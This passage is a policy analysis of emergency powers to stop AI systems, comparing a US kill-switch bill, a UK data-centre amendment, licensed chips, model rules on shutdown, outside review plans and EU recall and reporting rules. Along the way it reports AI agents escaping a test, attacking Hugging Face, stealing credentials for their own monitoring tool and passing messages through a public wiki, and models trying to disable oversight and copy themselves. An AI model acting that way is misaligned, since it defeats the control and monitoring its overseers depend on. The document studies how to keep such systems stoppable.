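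The summaries do not specify whether the governor, an agency head or a duty officer would sign the order, or what evidence that official would need. They also omit the penalty for refusing and any chance for the company to reply. A developer could presumably sue anyway, but nobody has proposed a deadline for a judge to hear the case. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, objects that "emergency" is a matter of judgement rather than something officials can measure. "Imminent danger" in a mine is also a matter of judgement, but the mining law helps inspectors by defining the term and making them describe the danger in writing. California's legislature could do the same.

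California is well placed to enforce a shutdown order because, by the state's count, 32 of the top 50 private AI companies have their headquarters there. The order's geographic reach is less clear. A hospital in Ohio may use a model that a California company runs in a Virginia data centre, and federal officials may want that model to stay online. The legislature would have to say whether the company must cut off everyone or only Californians.

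### Would either plan make a stop faster?

Supporters cite the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is a poor argument for a power to order shutdowns, because no official knew about the models until it was too late. It is also a weak argument for a kill switch, since OpenAI controlled the machines and could have stopped the tests in June. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI's technical report later showed that they had access for eleven and a half days. Quicker reporting would have helped more than a shutdown power or a switch, but a 15-day deadline is poorly suited to that.

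The case for requiring a switch is stronger for future models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system they no longer control. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, added that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Building a reliable switch takes time, so a company needs to start before it has a model that resists shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks the requirement could speed up AI, because customers will trust agents that can be shut down. He may be right about cautious buyers such as banks, but if customers want a switch, it is unclear why developers would need a law to make them build one.

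Chaudhry also warned of cyber attacks at machine speed. If he is right, even the four-hour decision in the timeline would be far too slow, and the useful part of the bill would be the switch the developer controls rather than the Secretary's order.

Critics doubt that a switch would work in an emergency. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. The developer could not carry out a shutdown order in this case, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over the electricity supply. The article's larger claim is that the switch would itself cause disaster. This is most plausible if criminals could trigger the switch or forge an order, or if a genuine order cut off a model that essential services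 relied on. TechRepublic raised a milder version of this last concern, that a sudden shutdown would disrupt businesses that depend on the model. Moving these businesses to an earlier version would avoid much of the harm, which is a good reason to make that measure compulsory.

The bill may also be too slow for a danger that officials foresee. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on 19 November, would instead allow targeted orders against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI. Officials could then act before anyone is hurt, but they would be relying on a prediction. Predictions can be wrong even when the evidence is fairly good, as it was when officials warned people not to eat tomatoes in 2008.

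### How easily could officials abuse the power?

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. That is a fair criticism of California's recommendations, which leave all three questions open. The Lieu–Moran bill clearly specifies who would give the order. It partly specifies what would be shut off, by listing the available measures and requiring proportionality.

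Its weak point is the test for when officials can order a shutdown. A loss of control does not require any harm, and agents make mistakes every day, so a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find a case in which one of its agents had done something its developer did not intend. The company would then depend on the proportionality rule, and on a court that sided with the military when it weighed Anthropic's financial losses against the Pentagon's needs. Adding a minimum level of harm or danger to the definition would make a pretext harder to find. Danger should count because officials would otherwise have to wait until harm had occurred.

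Even so, a Secretary would find it harder to act on a bad motive under the bill than under the laws that Lutnick and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used. The Secretary would need to identify a particular incident, consult two other officials and report to Congress. A false claim about an incident is easier to disprove than a vague claim about national security. But the public might not be able to check such a claim, because under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit.

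### The bill and the recommendations in December 2026

The bill is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. PRIA listed it as still in committee after 19 October, with ten Democrats and two Republicans as cosponsors. Rep. Ted Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that Congress had to act in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies. In late November he still hoped to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it.

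Lieu's position should improve in January, since he is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and his party won both chambers. But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto. Giella describes AI as one of the few policy areas with support from both parties, though the bill's two Republican cosponsors are weak evidence that it has such support.

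Bureau of AI reports that California's governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into law. Until the legislature passes a bill, the state has no new power to order a shutdown.

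## Stopping a system without its developer: data centres, chips and the model itself

The Lieu–Moran bill relies on the developer to carry out a stop, which is little help if the developer refuses or has lost control of the system. A state could instead order data centres to switch the system off, withhold the licences that future AI chips might need, or count on the model itself to obey. All three would skip developer review but would not shorten the time officials take to decide, which was about a day in June 2026.

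### The British amendment on data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding the data centre power to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2026. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, backed his clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on the clause with him. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

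The clause would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre, or only of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that there is a security or operational compromise of an important computer network, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to it, and that it poses a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

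A minister could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but only after something had gone wrong with a network. If a model was helping a group make a dangerous virus, the clause would apply only if the model had also contributed to a network break-in or breakdown. The system must also be available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which would probably exclude the research prototype in OpenAI's July test.

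The clause provides for better preparation than the Lieu–Moran bill. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. ControlAI has separately suggested a much bigger drill, in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months. Users would lose ten minutes of service a year, and the drill would reveal any switch that did not work in practice, although hospitals would need to know the date in advance.

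The clause is weaker on enforcement. An operator would commit an offence by breaking rules such as those on equipment and exercises, but the clause does not clearly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown direction. The regulations could fix this, and could also let officials enter and turn off systems themselves if they reasonably believed that an operator was about to commit an offence.

After such a forced shutdown, the minister would have to give written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. The clause requires notice only of action that officials have already taken, although TechRound reports that operators would receive notice before a shutdown wherever possible. An operator that obeyed the direction voluntarily would not get the notice the clause requires, though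 it could presumably still ask a court to review the minister's decision. The minister would also have to report each direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

### What else runs in the building

MPs debating the bill on 16 June discussed how heavily Britain relies on data centres. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel quotes the government's view that they "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Another MP said that about 55 percent of central government organisations had more than 60 percent of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. The tax authority and the National Health Service have multi-year agreements with these companies.

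If a minister closed one of these companies' data centres, the closure could interrupt tax payments and access to hospital records as well as stop the dangerous model. Closing a data centre that specialises in AI would do less collateral damage, but even these centres can serve many models and customers. The clause lets the minister stop the AI system alone, but does not require the minister to try this first. The data centre's operator may also not know which of its customers' machines run a particular model, in which case officials would have to ask the developer.

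Restarting could also be slow, because the operator of a data centre would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another before reopening. This is sensible after a real emergency, but the clause has no quicker procedure for reopening after a mistaken order, when the operator would have nothing to prevent.

A data centre that had rehearsed could probably switch off the right machines within minutes. Anthropic took nearly five hours to obey the Commerce Department's letter, so an order sent directly to data centres would have saved at most about five hours, or nine if officials had sent it at 1 pm instead of telephoning Anthropic. These estimates assume that officials knew where Fable 5 was running. Anthropic's models were spread across several companies' clouds, so officials would have had to send several orders and might have missed some machines.

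The state would gain those hours but lose the check by the developer, which knows the model best. A data centre operator can confirm that an order is genuine and names the right building, but it usually cannot tell whether an AI agent's traffic is an attack or a security test.

### The government's answer

The House of Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause, which had little chance without government support. On the same day, MPs rejected a different amendment, on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In early September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", as quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

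The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). Its spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's assessment that this opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

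This is a strong objection to relying on the power for most dangers, because the most capable models used in Britain are made and often run abroad, but a weaker objection to having the power at all. Switching off a London data centre would be useful if an agent running there were attacking the electricity grid, even if a copy later appeared in another country. Kokotajlo's comment is about superintelligence, whereas a criminal gang using a rented agent is a much more ordinary problem.

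The government preferred powers over the organisations that use risky technology. Amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let it order a provider of essential services, such as an electricity company, to stop using or disable another company's product that posed a risk to national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and officials would normally have to consult both companies first and give reasons. They could skip the consultation and withhold the reasons to protect national security, and could require the companies to keep the order secret.

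An order of this kind leaves the model running but removes it from the control room, where it could do the most damage. Other users keep their access, so a mistaken order does far less harm than mistakenly closing a data centre. It would not protect against an attacker who reaches the grid from outside.

In October the government added another clause on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose was to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and penalise those that don't cooperate, and that Parliament has very little time to examine it. The complaint about procedure is fair, but inspections might at least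 have let officials learn about tests like OpenAI's, which a switch could not do.

### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence, Axios reports. A state could then stop a system by refusing to renew the licences for the chips that run it.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity number and a public key, a long number that the chip uses to check signatures.
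2. The licence issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency, keeps the matching private key secret. It writes a short digital licence with the chip's number and an end date, and signs it with the private key.
3. The chip checks the signature and the date. A forger without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes the check.
4. Before the licence runs out, the data centre asks for a new one, and the issuer signs it.
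5. To stop the chip, the issuer refuses to sign. The chip keeps working until the end date and then shuts down or slows to a crawl.

The chip also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back, or a counter that limits how many calculations each licence covers.

The time this takes depends almost entirely on how long a licence lasts. Suppose every licence lasts 30 days and the chips renew on different days. If the issuer stops renewing, half the chips will still be working after 15 days and a few will work for nearly 30. A model can run on a small part of the fleet, so a complete stop takes the full 30 days. Matching the five hours Anthropic took in June would require licences that last no more than five hours.

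Five-hour licences would be technically possible. A fleet of a million chips would need 4.8 million licences a day, or about 55 a second, which a modest computer system can sign. But a five-hour failure at the issuer would stop every chip in the scheme, including those that hospitals rely on. A longer licence would give engineers more time to repair such a failure but would also let a dangerous system run longer.

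The issuer could also send a chip a signed command to stop at once. The data centre's owner could block that command, but the chip would still stop when its licence expired. This combination seems the best use of licences. Waiting for a licence to expire is too slow for most emergencies, but it could eventually stop a company that defied an order or a smuggler who took chips abroad.

Chip licences remove more checks than a data centre order does. The issuer can't see what a chip is calculating, so it could cut off a cancer research project in the same way as a runaway agent. It also doesn't have to issue an order. An official who wanted to punish a company could delay its renewals and blame a technical fault, leaving the company with no written order to challenge in court. A licensing law should therefore treat a refusal or an unexplained delay as an order, require the issuer to give written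 reasons, and let the company challenge it.

No state can use locks built into chips to stop the world's AI systems today. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank acknowledges that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that every advanced chip had a lock. Data centres would still contain chips without one for years, since nobody can add a tamper-proof lock to a chip after it leaves the factory.

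### Whose orders does the model follow?

The people who control the servers can stop a hosted model without its cooperation because, however it was trained, it can't do anything once the servers stop running it. Its disposition to cooperate matters when it is running an agent that could obstruct the stop, or when those people refuse to act.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists three kinds of "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Governments are not among them. If a ministry opened an account and typed an order, Claude would treat the ministry as a user. If the ministry emailed an agent running on Claude, the agent would treat the email as information to consider, not as an instruction. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come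 from Anthropic.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, has a similar structure. The December 2025 version gives the document's fixed rules the most authority, followed by instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on the model, and from users. Governments have no rank of their own here either, and text that the model finds in a file or on a web page has no authority by default.

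Like Claude, OpenAI's models would therefore normally receive a state's demand through their developer. Both documents also tell the model not to resist or evade a shutdown. This behaviour is probably the most useful thing a state could ask of a model, because it helps whoever lawfully controls the machines without requiring the model to judge who that is.

The case is harder if the developer itself acts illegitimately. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that its weights have been stolen or that the company's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. A state that wanted the model stopped would get much of what it wanted, provided Claude recognised the misconduct. But a dishonest developer controls most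 of what Claude sees, and contesting an order in court is not extreme misconduct.

Under the Model Spec, the most basic rules can come only from the published document, so an OpenAI employee should not be able to override them by messaging the model. This protects against a rogue employee, but much less against the company deciding to retrain the model.

### Should a model obey a state directly?

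The best argument for a model that obeys a state's stop order is that the order would work even if everyone else failed. An agent could halt within seconds without help from an engineer, a lawyer or a data centre, and the state would not need the cooperation of a developer that had itself become the danger. Downloaded copies of the model would in principle obey too, but people could train this behaviour away or keep their copies offline, so here the order would mainly stop careless users.

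The main objection to training a model to obey state stop orders is that it can't verify who sent them. It receives text, and anybody can type "by order of the Home Secretary". Software outside the model could check a digital signature, but whoever runs the machine could remove or fake the check. If that software is reliable, it can stop the model directly, so there is little reason to train the model to obey.

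States also disagree about when a model should be stopped. In June 2026 the US government wanted Fable 5 offline while hospitals and researchers in Britain were using it. If any recognised government could stop a model worldwide, the most restrictive one would decide for everybody. A stop limited to the government's own country would require detecting where users were, and people could evade it much as they evade national website blocks.

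The danger also depends on which orders the model would obey. A forger could cause an outage if the model accepted only orders to stop, but if it also accepted other government orders, a forger or a real government could turn it against its users. For hosted models, even accepting only stop orders seems not worth the risk, since it would save little time compared with a shutdown by a developer or data centre that has practised.

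### Forged orders and stolen keys

Anyone who stole a minister's credentials could use a fast switch as quickly as the minister could. In the same debate on Sobel's bill, according to Hansard, the chair of Parliament's national security committee warned that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. The chair of the science committee cited the American order against Fable 5, issued four days earlier, as a reason to worry about Britain's reliance on foreign companies. Allies whose hospitals used a London data centre could reasonably have the same worry about a British switch.

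Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. The range is useful, but an intruder who took over an operator's login might be able to halt the whole account. The intruder could be the AI system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents stole access to the credentials for the tool monitoring them. The keys to a switch should therefore be on a separate network from the systems it stops.

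Requiring signatures from several officials makes forgery harder without necessarily making a stop slower. Suppose each official answers within 15 minutes 90 percent of the time, and a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of stealing any one official's key. If these chances are independent, the combined probabilities are as follows.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough officials answer within 15 minutes | Yearly chance that a thief can forge an order |
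|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | 97% | About 1 in 3,400 |
| All three of three | 73% | 1 in a million |
| Any three of five | 99% | About 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring any two of three officials to authorise an order is both faster and safer than relying on one, because the order can go ahead while one of the three is asleep. The real figures would be worse if all the officials used the same software or were on the same plane, so they should work in different places and keep their keys on different equipment.

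Other safeguards add different delays. A computer can check a signature in well under a second, and the serial number and expiry time that prevent someone from reusing an old order add no noticeable delay. Calling the ministry back on a number the company already has takes a few minutes if someone is on duty, but at a weekend it could take until Monday if nobody is. Before a full shutdown, the system could alert the developer and wait ten minutes, so that an engineer has time to point out that the order names the wrong model. If nobody replied, the shutdown would go ahead. Ten minutes is too long during some attacks, so officials might need the power to skip the wait by providing an extra signature.

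These safeguards can show that an order is genuine, but not that it is justified. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter would have passed a signature check, because he did send it. Several signers could catch a mistaken or abusive order only if they looked at the evidence and were free to refuse, so at least one should be someone the government can't dismiss.

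## Fast outside review: American proposals and the European Union's procedure

A developer that checks whether an order is justified has a conflict of interest, and courts are usually slow. After the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, several American writers proposed that technical experts outside the company should check an alarm within days. The European Union already has a procedure for outside checks on such models, but it is not designed to work quickly.

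### A review in 72 hours

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposed a federal agency to review the security of frontier models. It would normally examine a model for 30 days before release. For a credible and acute threat from a model already in use, it would follow a faster procedure:

1. The agency has 72 hours to check the specific claim that raised the alarm.
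2. If the claim holds up, the agency issues a temporary order that fits the danger.
3. Independent experts validate the finding, and the agency gives its full reasons in writing within 30 days.
4. If the agency misses a deadline, the order lapses.

The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and the company could go to court. The order could stop short of a shutdown, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a more serious one might lead to more limited access and better record-keeping. Rasser would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

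If the agency had started its review when Amazon's chief executive warned officials on 11 June, it would have finished by 14 June, two days after the actual order. Its written reasons would have been due by 14 July, but Anthropic had Fable 5 back online on 1 July. The deadlines alone would therefore not have ended the stop sooner. The first check would have helped more, because it might have led to a patch instead of a shutdown.

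A 72-hour review is a long time if an attack is already under way. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and finished their attack in about three days. Rasser is not entirely clear about whether the agency could act sooner. He describes the order as following the review but also writes that an acute threat would "trigger an emergency order". A law based on his plan should let the agency impose a narrow restriction at once and use the 72 hours to decide whether to keep it.

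### Are 72 hours and 30 people enough?

Rasser argues that a three-day evaluation could work, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would be doing "claim triage". It would already have test results from before the release, and would only have to find out whether one reported technique changed them.

This method suits claims like Amazon's report on Fable 5. Testers could have repeated Amazon's examples on Fable 5 and other models within a day, leaving two days to try the technique on real software.

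The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser wants to turn into the new agency, has about 30 staff. If ten of them were qualified to test a jailbreak and each worked eight hours a day, they would have 240 working hours in three days. That seems enough for one narrow claim, but it would not be enough for two or three difficult claims at once, especially if the same people were also doing 30-day reviews of new models. Simultaneous alarms are realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed separate intrusions by their models within ten days of each other in July 2026.

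The center has completed more than 40 evaluations, which supports Rasser's claim that it would not start from nothing. It also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Meta and Amazon are not on that list, so if someone raised an alarm about one of their models, the center might have no earlier results for comparison. Even good results go out of date when a developer changes its safeguards.

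The center is also short of money. It has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year. Without that money, a 72-hour review is plausible for a single well-described jailbreak but not for emergencies in general.

The later steps could be harder than the first check. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that government testers and developers may disagree about how severe a flaw is and how to repair it. It doubted that 30 days was long enough to settle such disputes before a release. The dispute over Fable 5 supports this doubt, because Anthropic and the government argued for more than two weeks over whether the repairs were good enough.

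Rasser's rule that late orders lapse would protect companies from an agency that stopped answering, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary's silence would count as a refusal to lift an order. But Rasser's rule could also put a dangerous model back in service because ten overworked testers missed a deadline. The rule could let a judge grant one short extension if the agency showed that it had found a real danger and needed more time.

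### Should the developer get a chance to fix it first?

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published a plan that gives the developer a larger role. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado models the process on how security researchers report software flaws. Officials would describe the jailbreak to the company in confidence, and the company would have a fixed period to repair its safeguards and show that the repair worked. Officials would escalate only if the company failed to do so. Even then, they would start with milder steps, such as adding safeguards against the dangerous behaviour or limiting the model to approved users.

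Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but she does not say how long the repair period should be. With Fable 5, a one-week period would have ended in escalation, while a three-week period probably would not have. Anybody could have used the bypass during either period.

Waiting would probably have been reasonable for Fable 5, since the bypass seems to have added little risk, but it worked badly with Grok. The cases differed partly because Anthropic wanted to fix its model while X was reluctant, but also because Grok was already causing harm on a huge scale.

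A better version of Maldonado's plan would restrict the dangerous feature while the company fixes it. With Grok, that would have meant no photo editing until X had a working filter. Maldonado mentions such a restriction as a form of escalation, so it would come after the repair had failed.

Maldonado also thinks that officials should have to show that a model's dangerous ability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. This would have been an excellent test to run in June, but making it a strict requirement would be too generous to developers. People could make fake nude images before Grok, but Grok made it free, easy and public. And if two hosted models could both help with an attack, each developer could argue against a stop by citing the other's model.

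Companies need to know in advance which jailbreaks would justify an order. Maldonado proposes a standard severity rating, like those security researchers use for software flaws. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for a published threshold between a bug that a developer can patch and a national security emergency, and for a notice period before an order takes effect. A notice period is sensible for most orders, but an emergency law would need to let officials shorten it to minutes.

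### Amodei's proposals for blocking unsafe models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. Axios covered the essay in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) on 10 June, two days before a government order stopped Anthropic's own models. Amodei compares powerful models to aircraft and proposes that outside experts test each one for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.

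OpenAI had published a much weaker proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal's outside evaluator would have no power to block a release.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) offers lawmakers a set of options. In extreme cases, an agency could restrict a model that people were already using. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to sue the developer instead of issuing an order itself. If a catastrophe was imminent, a temporary restriction could take effect before the court ruled, and would end after a set period unless the court upheld it.

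This last option is probably the best idea in the framework. It allows a fast stop that the agency cannot prolong just by delaying. It also gives the decision to a judge, who is more independent of the government than Rasser's agency would be. Its success would depend on how long the set period is, which Anthropic leaves open. A judge would need expert help to decide a technical dispute in two weeks, and Rasser's testers could provide it.

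Another of Anthropic's options would make an emergency stop much harder. To limit what a hostile official could do, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk, and not on its own assessment. But Amazon found its bypass within days of Fable 5's launch, and developers would have to publish risk reports only every six months. The agency would have had no grounds to act unless an evaluator could quickly produce a new assessment.

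### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

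The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that no other department or official could suspend a model. The bill would therefore have required a judge's approval for an order like the one in June.

Safety campaigners reacted angrily. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Under the draft, the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode complained that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and developers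 could pay them.

Calvin's complaint seems right, and one more sentence in the bill would fix the problem. Requiring a judge is more defensible, since Anthropic had good reason to distrust officials after the Pentagon's designation. But even an urgent court order takes too long when an attack is in progress, and the draft seems to have dropped the temporary restriction Anthropic suggested in June. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, but that is only partly true.

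After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Congress also has the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that Hashim considers stronger. The act would let the government halt dangerous models and set standards for the evaluators.

### How the European Union can recall a model

The European Union can remove a model from its market under existing law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of task. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main powers and quotes a Commission spokesman, who said in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

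| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 | Time it could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | First formal requests on 24 August | The Commission sets a deadline for each request |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or through experts, and demand access to it | No formal evaluation announced | No fixed limit |
| Dialogue | Discuss the problem and make the provider's promises binding | Informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | No fixed limit |
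| Order | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced | No fixed limit |
| Fine | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced | The provider must first have time to reply |

A company can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model, which gives it some reason to cooperate with the early steps. The law firm CMS explained that, under the draft of the detailed rules, the Commission could ask for a model's source code and weights. The final rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

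The Commission normally holds a dialogue with the developer before it orders anything. This form of developer review could catch a factual mistake, but it could also let a company stall, because the dialogue has no fixed time limit. The Act allows the dialogue but does not require it, so the Commission could probably skip it in an emergency.

The right to reply before a fine should not delay a stop either. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer the Commission's findings. But under the final text on EUR-Lex, the Commission can request measures before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine.

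The technology industry's main worry about the draft was the power to order interim measures. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), CCIA Europe objected that the AI Act did not authorise such measures against general-purpose models, and that companies would have no right to be heard first. It also warned that an order could disrupt the many products built on one model. These are reasonable objections to a long order. For a short one, a hearing within two days, as American food law requires, would resolve most of the complaint about the right to be heard.

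### How fast has the Commission been?

So far the Commission has used its powers slowly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, before the powers took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after they took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen writes that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

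The Commission first relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, then found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about the summer's intrusions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) dates the news of those requests to 14 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In November, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

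Asking questions first was defensible because the companies had already stopped the tests. The Commission might act faster if a model were causing harm that day, but nobody has seen it act quickly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible has 36 staff. That is only slightly more than the American center has, and the unit's job includes routinely supervising more than 30 companies.

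Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these intrusions. One difficulty is that OpenAI never offered one of the two models in its test to customers, and a model that is not on the European market cannot be recalled from it. An order covering only Europe would also not stop agents in an American data centre from attacking European computers. The recall power is therefore better suited to a danger like Grok's, where people in Europe are using a public product, than to a runaway test.

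### How soon must a developer report an incident?

Even a well-staffed reviewer can't check a danger that nobody has reported. 高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their own deadlines.

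| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
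| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. Suppose OpenAI's staff had treated the alert on 27 June 2026 as reportable under all three sets of rules, and the RAISE Act had been in force. OpenAI would have had to notify New York by 30 June and the AI Office by 2 July, at least nine days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline, which the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's framework share, would have been too late to ensure a report before the attack.

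The harder problem is that the June events might not have counted as reportable. Anthropic's framework, which borrows heavily from California's law, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had injured nobody in June, so a company's lawyers could honestly have concluded that there was nothing to report.

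The EU had a smaller dispute of this kind in September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. If so, the requirement to report "without undue delay" is too vague to be much use in an emergency.

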